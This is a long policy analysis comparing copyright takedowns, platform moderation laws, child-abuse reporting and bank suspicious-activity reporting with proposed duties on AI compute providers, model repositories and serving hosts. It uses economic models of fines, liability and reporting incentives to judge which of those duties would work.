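The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects online services from liability for their users' copyright infringements. In return, a service must promptly remove material when a copyright owner sends it a notice. The user can reply with a counter-notice asking the service to restore the material. No official or judge examines either claim unless somebody sues.

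CREATe, a British centre for copyright research, cites a 2006 study that counted only 734 takedown notices to Google from March 2002 onward. Large copyright owners later began using software that searches for copies and sends notices automatically. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) used a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests made over six months, most of them about Google's web search. Copyright Evidence's *Karaganis and Urban (2015)* dates these requests to 2013 and puts the sample size at 1,800.

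Researchers read the sampled requests by hand and found nearly 30 per cent questionable. In about 4 per cent, the material did not match the work it had supposedly copied, which would mean about 4.5 million such mistakes in the whole set. Another 15 per cent did not clearly identify the work or the alleged copy. About 7 per cent raised a question of fair use, the American exception that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism.

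In 2016, Google was acting on 97.5 per cent of takedown requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. If it treated the 2013 requests similarly, it refused at most 2.5 in every 100. About 30 in every 100 were questionable, so at least 27 of those succeeded, even if Google refused only questionable ones. A questionable request may still be valid, however.

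The results for Google's image search look worse, with 70 per cent of requests in serious doubt. However, one person sent 53 per cent of all the requests, and the researchers thought all of hers were probably invalid. Excluding hers, about 36 per cent were in serious doubt.

Counter-notices did little to correct these mistakes. Urban and colleagues found none in their samples, and the services they interviewed said users rarely sent them. Stanford CIS (2021) describes a survey in which only 34 per cent of people said they would challenge a removal they believed was wrong. In a French survey, 58 per cent of people whose upload had been blocked had challenged the latest decision, and 56 per cent of those challenges succeeded. People with a good case are probably more likely to challenge a decision, so the success rate overstates the share of all removals that were wrong.

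In 2004, a Dutch campaign group tested hosts directly. It posted a nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten internet providers and then sent them false copyright complaints. Seven removed the essay. A study of removal requests about Israeli websites was more favourable to complainants. Two thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, mostly because of one abusive sender, but at least 88 per cent of the copyright requests identified clear infringements.

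The 30 per cent figure is a limited guide to other systems. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices mostly went to Google. Google also helped pay for the research, although Urban and colleagues say it did not direct their methods or review the results. Most of the services they interviewed received far fewer notices and still had people read them. Stanford CIS also acknowledges that there is much less evidence about hosts that ignore valid complaints, so nobody can say whether hosts wrongly remove material more often than they wrongly refuse to remove it.

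### Germany's deadlines

Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required large social networks to remove manifestly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. Companies that systematically failed to do so could be fined up to €50 million. Critics expected companies to delete lawful posts, because deletion was quicker and safer than careful legal analysis.

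According to their first reports, which covered the first half of 2018, the companies rejected most complaints. Facebook removed 21 per cent of the 1,704 posts that users reported under the law, YouTube removed 27 per cent of about 215,000, and Twitter removed 11 per cent of about 265,000. But the reports do not include the number of deleted posts that were lawful, and a platform could also delete posts under its own rules without assessing them under German law.

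Facebook's low number of complaints came partly from the way it collected them. In 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for incomplete reporting. The office found that the form for complaints under the law was too hard to locate and that Facebook had counted only some of the complaints it received. If a regulator had compared Facebook's complaint numbers with YouTube's, any difference would therefore have reflected the companies' forms as much as their users' conduct.

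France went further, with a one-hour deadline for some material. Its Constitutional Council struck down the removal duties before they took effect because such short deadlines threatened freedom of expression. Austria's law took effect, but the EU's Court of Justice found it incompatible with the single market. Austria and Germany had promised to withdraw their laws when EU-wide rules arrived, and none of the three national schemes was in force by 2025.

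### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, keeps the older European rule that hosts risk liability if they ignore notices of illegal content. It also requires platforms to give users reasons when removing their posts and to let them complain internally. If a user is still dissatisfied, the platform must take part in proceedings before a certified outside body. Platforms must also give priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have certified for their expertise. Public authorities can be trusted flaggers too.

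Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, take measures against those risks and pay for regular independent audits.

In the three-party model described earlier, the EU is the regulator, the platform is the intermediary and the user who posts illegal material is the target. The platform already moderated posts to keep its users and to discourage governments from intervening. Now it uses the same staff and software to apply public law as well. The platforms pay for this, which saves the EU money but makes it dependent on companies that profit from the attention posts attract. Meta alone reported in 2024 that it employed more than 40,000 people in moderation, and the EU has no comparable workforce to replace or check them.

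The Act has produced much more information about procedure than accuracy. Platforms submit their reasons to a public database, but the entries leave out the post itself, so outsiders cannot judge whether a decision was right. One certified appeals body, Appeals Centre Europe, reported in 2025 that it had decided more than 1,500 cases and found against the platform in over three quarters of them. These included cases the platform lost by default because it had not supplied the disputed material. The European Commission can demand internal information from the largest companies, but poor cooperation has limited what it has received.

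Much of the Act concerns people who have little bargaining power against a platform. A cloud customer with a contract worth tens of millions of dollars can usually call an account manager and involve its lawyers, but a hobbyist who uploads a model to a repository has about as little bargaining power as someone who posts a video.

### Reporting images of child abuse

American law requires online companies to report suspected images of child abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of them. NCMEC passes the reports to police in the United States and abroad. Companies have no general duty to search for such images, but many do, by comparing users' files with digital fingerprints of known images. In 2025, 78 companies had access to NCMEC's list of fingerprints.

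NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. More than 2,000 companies had registered to report, but just over 300 did, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the reports.

New reporting duties can reveal much that companies didn't report before. In 2024, Congress extended compulsory reporting to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Companies sent 8,480 reports about trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). These figures count reports, and several reports may concern the same child.

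NCMEC's figures give only a rough idea of how many reports the police can use. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act, usually including details of the user and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if it lacks such information or concerns an image that many people have already reported. In 2025 NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received by about two million, and NCMEC does not explain the difference, so the proportion of reports that were referrals is uncertain. More than a tenth of the companies' reports did not contain enough information to establish where the offence had happened.

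A referral also doesn't mean that anyone investigated. Germany's federal police, the BKA, received 205,728 of NCMEC's reports in 2024. Just over half, 106,353, concerned something criminal under German law, according to a joint statement by the German interior ministry, the BKA and the country's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). heise online's *Sexual abuse* quotes the BKA's president as saying that the force passed cases to state authorities 16,000 times. One case may combine several reports, so these figures don't show that only 8 per cent of the reports were useful. Where a report concerned nothing criminal in Germany because German law differs from American law, the company may have made no mistake.

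Poor reports can also make police stop reading good ones. *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms* (Hughes, 2026) describes testimony by Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line. Meta had repeatedly reported viral images and memes, and sent reports about hacked accounts that identified only the original owner. McNulty testified that about two thirds of the American police units specialising in child sexual exploitation had at one time declined Meta's tips. She complained to Meta in 2023 about problems that had already lasted for years, but said its reporting had improved more recently.

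Europe offers some evidence of what happens when companies stop scanning for child abuse material. EU privacy rules barred voluntary scanning from December 2020 until a temporary exemption took effect, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) reported in June that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month and argued that the lapse had changed nothing. That figure alone doesn't show whether the lapse had an effect, because the 2024 average was about 17,000 a month. In July, the BKA's president said that the lapse had opened a gap in detection and welcomed the EU's efforts to close it, according to the BKA's *Keine Entwarnung*.

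### Amazon's million reports

Companies can mark a report to NCMEC as related to generative AI. They marked 4,700 this way in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and NCMEC says none of those contained actionable information.

For months, the public misunderstood Amazon's reports of child sexual abuse material. In July 2025, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) announced that it had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the press release for a Senate bill cited the Times article. In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), established that Amazon had been scanning data it had gathered to train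 its models. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material.

In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn blames part of the confusion on NCMEC's form. Companies ticked its single "Generative AI" box for old photographs in training data, new images made by a model, and users' written requests. They could distinguish these only in a free-text field, and a company sending more than 2,000 reports a day was unlikely to write much there.

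Amazon's reports were also low in quality. The company had set its software to flag even weak matches with known images, which a spokesperson said produced "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon did not give a figure, so the number of genuine images is unknown. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports did not include the images, their digital fingerprints or where Amazon had found them. NCMEC also said it had learned of the false positives only in January.

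Amazon said it did not have the details that would make a report useful because of how it had sourced the data. That may explain why it could not name a website, but not why the images were missing, since Amazon must have had each file when its software compared it with the known ones. American law does not require a company to include these details, and NCMEC believed Amazon chose to leave them out.

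The check still did some good, because Amazon removed the flagged material before training its models. A government that wanted only clean training data might have called the programme a success. But the million reports gave police nothing to investigate, so they were useless for finding offenders. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated images were very low in volume, but NCMEC's later breakdown is less reassuring. Even without Amazon's reports, it lists more than 7,000 reports of users making or possessing such images, 30,000 of users trying to make them with uploaded images and written instructions, and 145,000 of users altering abuse images with AI tools. In another 133,000, about 40 per cent of the reports it lists, the company had not explained how AI was involved.

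### Banks and suspicious transactions

American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network when they suspect that a transaction above a certain value involves crime. The network received about 4.6 million of these reports from banks and other financial firms in the 2023 fiscal year. A bank may not tell the customer about the report. It must separately report every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not.

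The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. In 2017, their systems raised about 16 million alerts, from which the banks filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports. That year, the banks employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to prevent money laundering and enforce sanctions. At the median bank among those that kept track, 4 per cent of reports led to an enquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held for all 640,000 reports, about one alert in 600 led to an enquiry.

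The institute wanted lighter rules, and the 4 per cent figure understates how much the police use the reports, because investigators can search the Treasury's database without contacting the bank. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that more than 72 per cent of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in investigations. The two findings are compatible, since most investigators may use the database even though most of its entries never lead to an enquiry.

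Compliance takes a larger share of expenses at small banks. Among the 11 banks in the same audit, direct compliance costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest.

Some banks avoid the work by refusing customers. In a 2018 survey of banks near the Mexican border, the Government Accountability Office estimated that 80 per cent had closed accounts because of the risk of money laundering. Some of those customers had probably behaved suspiciously. But a similar share of banks also limited or refused accounts for whole categories of customer, such as businesses that handle a lot of cash, because those customers attracted closer attention from regulators. A shopkeeper in such a category could lose an account without doing anything wrong.

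### Testing the analogy

The table compares these systems with the two kinds of AI intermediary that differ most from each other.

| Point of comparison | Online platforms | Banks | Compute providers | Model repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Hundreds, with a few dominant | Thousands | A few large ones | A few large sites and many small alternatives |
| Size and frequency of decisions | Millions of small ones | Millions of alerts, with customers of all sizes | Few large training jobs, each very costly | Thousands of uploads, mostly by small users |
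| Clarity of the rule | Clear for known images, unclear for insults or fair use | Clear for cash totals, unclear for suspicion | Clear for a run's size, unclear for its danger | Clear for a declared purpose, unclear for hidden abilities |
| Visibility of the offence | Often visible in the post | Hidden in a pattern of payments | Size visible, purpose hidden | Often hidden until someone tests the model |
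| Reversing a mistake | The post can return, but late | The customer may struggle to find another bank | Lost training time does not return | A removed file can return, but downloads cannot be recalled |

Because there are so few compute providers, one provider's reporting habits could distort a regulator's view of the whole industry. Amazon sent nearly three quarters of all AI-related reports in 2025, in a system with more than 300 reporting companies. If one of five cloud providers set its classifier as loosely as Amazon set its image scanner, it could easily send most of the regulator's reports. But a regulator can meet with five companies every month and ask them to explain their numbers.

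The difference in volume matters even more. The 108 million takedown requests that Urban and colleagues sampled arrived at an average of about seven a second, mostly at one company, which is too many for any staff to read. A cloud provider might have only a hundred customers a year with jobs large enough to report, and it could assign a named investigator to each. The error rates of automated takedown therefore have very little relevance to checks on frontier training, though they are much more relevant to a serving host that examines billions of requests.

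A duty on cloud providers to report training runs above 10^26 operations is more like a bank's duty to report cash transactions above $10,000 than its duty to report suspicious activity. The provider and the bank only have to count, though the provider's count is less exact. If the law instead required providers to report "dangerous" training, their task would be vaguer, like the search for suspicious activity that led 19 banks to examine 16 million alerts.

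Copyright takedown also depends on someone noticing the infringement and complaining. Film studios look for copies of their films, but nobody outside the developer is likely to notice an undeclared training run, so a compute provider cannot rely on complaints to find one. A model repository can expect complaints about a model that imitates a singer or makes fake nude images of a celebrity, but probably not about one that is unusually good at writing malicious software until somebody has used it.

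Under the copyright law, a wrongly removed video can return to the site at least ten days after a counter-notice, a delay that Urban and colleagues want to abolish. If a provider suspended a developer with 30,000 chips for ten days, the developer would lose 7.2 million chip-hours, worth $14.4 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, and its product would be delayed. For a repository, a delay in removing a dangerous model does more harm than a delay in restoring a wrongly removed one.

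### Lessons for compute providers

Amazon's experience is a reason to specify what a report must contain. A report about a large training run should state the customer's legal entity, the type and number of chips, the dates, the estimated operations and the assumptions behind the estimate. It should have separate boxes for runs the customer declared, runs the provider inferred from usage, and suspicions about identity. Otherwise a legislature could mistake ordinary declared projects for a surge in secret training, as American politicians mistook old photographs for AI-generated ones.

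Providers also need feedback on which reports were useful. Meta's reports caused problems for years, and Amazon sent a million reports before improving them. A regulator that receives a few dozen reports a year could respond to every one.

Banks have a habit of dropping whole categories of customer, and there is a serious risk that compute providers will do the same. A provider has good reason to investigate before losing a customer worth $100 million, but much less reason to spend $50,000 investigating a university laboratory or a start-up with foreign investors when that customer brings in a profit of $20,000. The regulator should therefore count refusals and closed accounts as well as reports, and ask for an explanation when providers keep rejecting or dropping the same kind of customer.

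### Lessons for repositories

A repository that acts on complaints should expect the abuses seen under copyright law. Rivals may complain about competing models, and one obsessive person may send half of all the notices. Urban and colleagues recommend making senders declare, under penalty of perjury, that the substance of their claims is accurate. Stanford CIS describes an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec in which an uploader could pay a deposit to appeal a removal to an outside arbiter, and the platform paid if the uploader won. This significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The deposit would have to be small for a student who uploads models for free.

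The European rules on giving reasons and hearing appeals also suit repositories, which have many users, most of whom have little power against the host. Deadlines need more care, because twenty-four hours may be enough to remove a model whose page describes it as a tool for making fake nude images of women, but not to test whether a general model can provide dangerous biological information. A host facing a large fine would be tempted to remove the general model without testing it.

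Shared lists of digital fingerprints work well for known abuse images but would help only partly with models. They could stop people from uploading an exact copy of a model that another site had removed. But further training changes the file and its ordinary fingerprint, so a slightly altered model would pass.

### What carries over to neither

These rates are not suitable for forecasting how checks on AI would perform. The 30 per cent of takedown requests that were questionable came from copyright owners' software, and the 4 per cent of bank reports that led to enquiries came from banks looking for many kinds of crime among millions of payments. Compute providers counting chip-hours and repositories testing models would be doing different tasks from these and from each other.

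The EU's arrangement with social media companies would also be hard to reproduce. Those companies had built large moderation systems for commercial reasons before the EU gave them public duties, so the extra cost was fairly small. Compute providers can measure a training run with their billing and monitoring systems, but they have no comparable staff to investigate what customers are building, and small repositories have few staff at all. If a government requires either kind of firm to judge AI models, it will have to wait for the firm to build the necessary system, and someone will have to pay for it.

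## Setting penalties, liability and payment

A government that orders a provider to check its customers cannot easily tell how hard the provider is trying. A provider that misses an undeclared training run may have ignored obvious signs or been careful but unlucky. Economists call this hidden action, or moral hazard. Khan and Wright (2022), in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, give the example of property insurance. An owner whose insurer pays for any damage may leave the kitchen unattended while cooking, and the insurer can see that there was a fire but not whether the owner was careful.

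The government therefore has to influence the provider's effort indirectly, through what the provider pays or earns depending on what happens. These payments partly determine the provider's bias, which the delegation model treated as fixed.

### When a provider turns a customer away

A provider with doubts about a customer has to decide whether to serve it. Let q be the probability, in the provider's own estimate, that the customer is breaking the rule. Serving the customer earns the provider a margin M. If the breach is real, the government discovers it and fines the provider F with probability a. If the provider refuses a lawful customer, it bears a cost W, such as compensation or damage to its reputation. It refuses when

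q × a × F > M + (1 − q) × W.

The left side is the fine the provider expects if it serves the customer, and the right side is what it expects to lose by refusing. The table shows the result when M is $50 million, a is 0.5 and W is zero.

| Fine | Expected fine if the breach is certain | The provider refuses when its suspicion exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $7.5 million | Never refuses |
| $500 million | $250 million | 20 per cent |
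| $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | 4 per cent |

The $15 million fine never deters a provider, because even one that knows its customer is breaking the law would expect to pay $7.5 million and earn $50 million. The fine would have to exceed $100 million to affect this decision.

The chance of discovery matters as much as the size of the fine. If the government discovered only one breach in 20 and the fine was $500 million, a provider that knew of a breach would face an expected fine of $25 million, and it would keep the customer.

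W, the provider's cost of wrongly refusing a customer, is zero if the contract lets the provider suspend anyone without explanation or compensation and nobody else objects. If W were $50 million, the provider would need more evidence before acting. Its threshold would rise from 20 to 33 per cent under the $500 million fine, and from 4 to about 8 per cent under the $2.5 billion fine.

### Fines that equal the harm

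It seems natural to set the fine so that, on average, the provider pays for all the harm its customer does. If an undeclared training run causes $1.25 billion of harm on average and the government discovers half of such runs, the fine should be $2.5 billion. The provider then refuses any customer it thinks is more than 4 per cent likely to carry out an undeclared run.

This is too cautious, because the provider's $50 million margin is only part of what its service is worth. Suppose a lawful developer and its users gain another $250 million beyond what they pay. In millions of dollars, the expected value to society of serving the customer is

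50 + (1 − q) × 250 − q × 1,250,

which is positive until q reaches 20 per cent. The provider therefore refuses every customer between 4 and 20 per cent, although society would be better off if it served them. At 10 per cent, for example, serving the customer is worth $150 million to society, but the provider compares a $50 million margin with an expected fine of $125 million. It bears all of the harm and receives only a sixth of the benefit from a lawful customer.

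The government could correct this by cutting the fine to $500 million, which moves the threshold to 20 per cent. Alternatively, it could keep the fine at $2.5 billion and make the provider pay $250 million to any lawful customer it refuses, which also moves the threshold to 20 per cent.

The two corrections give the provider different incentives to investigate. If a customer has a 2 per cent chance of being in breach, the provider would serve them under either correction. A conclusive investigation that found a breach would lose the provider $50 million but save it an expected fine of $250 million or $1.25 billion. The investigation is therefore worth $4 million to the provider under the lower fine and $24 million under the higher one. It is also worth $24 million to society, so under the lower fine the provider would skip worthwhile investigations that cost between $4 million and $24 million.

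In theory, the high fine with compensation gives the right incentive for both decisions. But a court would have to estimate what a developer would have earned from a model it never trained. A developer with a good cover story might also collect compensation after a provider refuses its unlawful run.

A flat fine also puts small customers at a disadvantage. A university laboratory that earns the provider a $20,000 margin would lose its account under the $500 million fine if the provider's suspicion exceeded 1 in 12,500. Setting the fine at ten times the margin on each customer would keep the threshold at 20 per cent for all of them. That is fairly sensible for compute providers, because a customer that spends little cannot train a very large model, but it would be useless for a serving host, where someone paying $20 a month could do serious harm.

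### Why large fines can make reports useless

If the law lets a provider report a doubtful customer to the government, the provider can avoid the fine and keep the profit from that customer. If a report costs $10,000 in staff time, a provider facing a $500 million fine will report any customer it thinks has more than a 1 in 25,000 chance of misusing the service. For the provider to report only customers above a 20 per cent chance, the fine would have to be about $100,000. A fine that leads providers to refuse customers sensibly can therefore be thousands of times too large for a reporting duty.

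*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks and money laundering. The bank first decides whether to pay for monitoring a transaction. If it does, it receives an imperfect signal of whether the transaction is criminal, then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, not the signal, and decides how much effort to put into investigating. It fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but never for a needless report.

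The same model applies to a cloud provider with 100 large customers, ten of whom are breaking the rule. Checking a customer costs $50,000 and reporting one costs $10,000. The check is right 90 per cent of the time, so it flags nine of the ten offenders and nine of the 90 lawful customers. If the provider reports those 18, half the customers on the government's list are offenders. Reporting all 100 would give the government no information about which customers are breaking the rule.

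Suppose the government discovers 10 per cent of the offenders that the provider does not report. The next table gives the provider's average cost per customer, including expected fines. As in Takáts's model, the provider cannot report a customer it has not checked, because a report requires details.

| Fine | No checks | Checks, and reports the 18 suspicious customers | Checks, and reports everyone |
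|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | $56,800 | $60,000 |
| $7 million | $70,000 | $58,800 | $60,000 |
| $9 million | $90,000 | $60,800 | $60,000 |

The provider chooses the cheapest option in each row. It does no checks when the fine is $5 million, reports the right customers at $7 million, and reports everyone at $9 million. The fine produces useful reports only between about $5.8 million and $8.2 million. Takáts finds that above that range, the government catches no more offenders than it would with no reports, and society is worse off than with no fines because it pays for checks and reports from which the government learns nothing.

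His most surprising result is that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. A more worried government will investigate more, so the provider is more likely to be fined. In the example, if the government began to discover 20 per cent of unreported offenders, the $7 million fine would have the same effect on the provider as a $14 million fine had before, and it would start reporting everyone. The workable range for the fine would fall to between $2.9 million and $4.1 million. A legislature that responded to a frightening incident by increasing both inspections and fines could easily lose the useful reports it had been getting.

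Sometimes no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the provider check would also make it report everyone. This would happen if each check cost $80,000. Takáts proposes charging for each report, since unnecessary reports make the others less informative. In this case, a $5,000 fee would make a workable fine possible again. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, because the fee only needs to make an extra report costly to the firm that files it.

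Takáts also supports his theory with American data. Fines imposed by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' suspicious activity reports grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, then by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. The network complained that banks were filing reports regardless of how suspicious the conduct was. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but the decline began before the network imposed these fines and may have had other causes. Takáts calls the evidence scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions for debate.

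Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. So regulators can put pressure on a provider without ruining its reports. An inspector can ask how a bank reached its decisions, whereas the fines in Takáts's model depend only on whether a report exists.

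*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which rules can reduce both missed crimes and needless reports yet deter fewer money launderers.

### Tasks that nobody can measure

A provider has several duties, and the government can measure some of them much better than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask why employers often pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist, when standard theory recommends paying for results. Part of their explanation is that rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the rest. For example, a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores may spend less time on what the test doesn't cover.

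For example, a provider's compliance team might have 2,000 working hours a month. A report on a customer's chip use takes two hours, and a regulator can count such reports. A proper investigation of who owns a customer takes 100 hours, and its paperwork looks much like that of a superficial one. With a fixed budget and reasonable professional standards, the team might write 200 reports and complete 16 investigations. If the regulator then pays for each report, the team can produce 1,000 by giving up investigations. The regulator would see five times as many reports, but the scheme would be worse at finding front companies.

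A similar failure occurred without a bonus when Amazon filed a million unusable reports of suspected abuse images. This happened because the law required reports but didn't require them to include useful details.

Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests that the government should sometimes pay a fixed sum, even if it could pay by results. If it pays a bonus, it needs to reward the harder task at a comparable rate, which requires some measure of quality. It could also divide the work, so that strong incentives for one task don't affect the other. A provider could pay an automated metering team for accurate and punctual records, and give its investigators a protected budget with no target for the number of cases. The government could also investigate cases itself and leave only the counting to the provider.

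Fines cause the same distortion. A government notices when a provider serves a customer that later causes a scandal, but not when the provider turns away a good one. If the government penalises only what it notices, it encourages providers to refuse customers.

### Harm that depends partly on luck

Khan and Wright ask how a regulator can make a social media platform limit disinformation when effort is costly and harm is random. In their model, more effort makes a harmful event less likely but never impossible. Each extra unit of effort costs more and prevents no more harm than the last. The best level of effort minimises the cost of effort plus the expected harm.

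A serving host faces a similar choice. The figures below are invented, and assume that a serious incident causes $100 million of harm.

| The host's effort | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of an incident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Basic filter | $2 million | 10% | $10 million | $12 million |
| Better filter, with staff to review flags | $6 million | 5% | $5 million | $11 million |
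| Staff review everything | $15 million | 4% | $4 million | $19 million |

Society does best with the better filter plus staff to review flags. Under strict liability, the host pays $100 million after every incident, however careful it was. Its own costs are then the totals in the last column, so it chooses the same option. The regulator only needs to know whether an incident happened and how much harm it caused, not what the host is doing.

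Khan and Wright doubt that strict liability would work for disinformation. Individuals commit the eventual harm, so it is hard to trace to a platform, and the damage is hard to estimate in advance. In the example, if the regulator could trace only half the incidents to the host and still charged $100 million, the host would choose the basic filter. A small host with total assets of $5 million would do nothing, because it could never pay more than that.

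Under a negligence rule, the host is liable only if it took less care than the regulator required. Khan and Wright model this with random audits and a fine for failing one. They prove that if the required level of care stays fixed, no fine can make the platform exceed it, because a platform that meets it faces no fine. If the regulator required only the basic filter, the host would spend $2 million whether the fine was $10 million or $10 billion.

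A fixed rule also weakens as people who want to misuse a platform learn to avoid its filters. The platform, unlike the regulator, has the data to keep up with them. Under a fixed rule, the platform might pass every audit with a filter that most criminals had learned to defeat.

A host may do more than the rule requires if it expects an incident to make the rule stricter. Suppose the regulator requires only the basic filter until an incident occurs, then makes the host review everything. A host that spends $6 million could save $4 million this year by returning to the basic filter, but that would raise the chance of an incident by 5 percentage points. The extra spending is worthwhile to the host only if an incident would cost it more than $80 million. Reviewing everything costs $9 million a year more than its present system, so the stricter rule would have to last about nine years to cost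 that much, ignoring interest and later incidents.

Khan and Wright find that such a rule leads to the best level of effort only if the regulator overreacts to an incident by requiring more than that level. In the example, if the regulator responded to an incident by requiring the $6 million system, a host that already had it would lose nothing, so hosts would have no reason to pay for it beforehand.

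This is an awkward policy for a government to announce, and it would impose unnecessary costs on hosts that were merely unlucky. The regulator also needs to know how much precautions cost the platform. Khan and Wright show that without that information, no required level of effort is right in every case, even if the regulator is as technically capable as the platform and knows the cost of the harm.

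### When a weak duty on one firm lowers safety

A duty on one firm can also change what another firm does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a generalist, which develops a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, such as software for doctors. The generalist chooses a level of safety first, and the specialist can then raise it. Each pays for its own contribution, and they share revenue that increases with the final level of safety. The regulator can set a minimum for either firm or both.

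In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of its contribution to safety. If the firms have agreed to share revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, because any more safety would cost a firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 0.5.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, which it already exceeds. The generalist knows that the specialist must now reach 0.49 to sell anything, even if it starts from zero. The generalist therefore contributes nothing and still receives half the revenue. The specialist makes a tiny profit by doing all the work, so it carries on, and the product ends up slightly less safe than before.

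The table solves the same example for other minimums.

| Minimum required | Generalist contributes | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
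| Generalist 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety by up to a quarter. A higher minimum raises safety, but the generalist then contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

Suitable duties on both firms double the safety level in this example and increase both profits. The firms could not achieve this by an ordinary promise, because the specialist moves last. Once the generalist had contributed 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the promised 0.5. The generalist would expect this and contribute less. A legal minimum makes both promises credible, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

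The result does not depend on these particular numbers. In the simple version, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum on the specialist lowers safety whenever both firms receive a share of the revenue. In a fuller version, where the firms also invest in performance, the proof requires that both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation, and that improving one does not make the other too expensive. A minimum can lower safety only if it is no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway. Safety can also fall when both firms have duties but the specialist bears most of the burden, though never when only the generalist has a duty. Letting the firms renegotiate their shares after the rule is announced does not reliably prevent the drop in safety.

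In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. The model also treats safety as a single quantity that firms can add to, and assumes penalties severe enough that nobody breaks the rule.

A serving host resembles the specialist if it adds its own filters to a developer's model and shares the revenue. If the law required only the host to meet a modest standard, the developer might leave more of the filtering to the host. This is a reason to give the developer a duty too.

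The comparison is much weaker for the other intermediaries. A compute provider that counts chip-hours adds nothing to the model's safety, so its work gives the developer no reason to do less safety work. A repository that distributes free models has no revenue to share with their developers. Laufer and colleagues' result therefore doesn't count against requiring compute providers to report large training runs or repositories to screen uploads.

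### Choosing a liability rule

The next table applies these models to the main ways of making a provider or host responsible.

| Rule | When the firm pays or receives money | How hard it checks | How it treats lawful customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Pays whenever a customer's breach causes harm | As hard as the expected penalty justifies | Refuses too many, unless wrongful refusal also costs it money |
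| Negligence | Pays if it took less care than required | Up to the required level and no further | Can serve them safely if the standard is clear |
| Safe harbour for removing material | Escapes liability if it acts on a complaint | Has little reason to look before anyone complains | Removes too much if keeping material is riskier |
| Safe harbour for good reporting | Pays no fines for a period after a satisfactory review | Depends on how thorough the review is | Has less reason to refuse or report them |
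| Process duty | Pays if it omits a required step, whether or not harm follows | Completes the listed steps | May refuse those whose margin doesn't cover the checks |
| Paid verification | Receives a fee for each completed check | Completes the paid checks, perhaps superficially | Has a reason to keep small customers |

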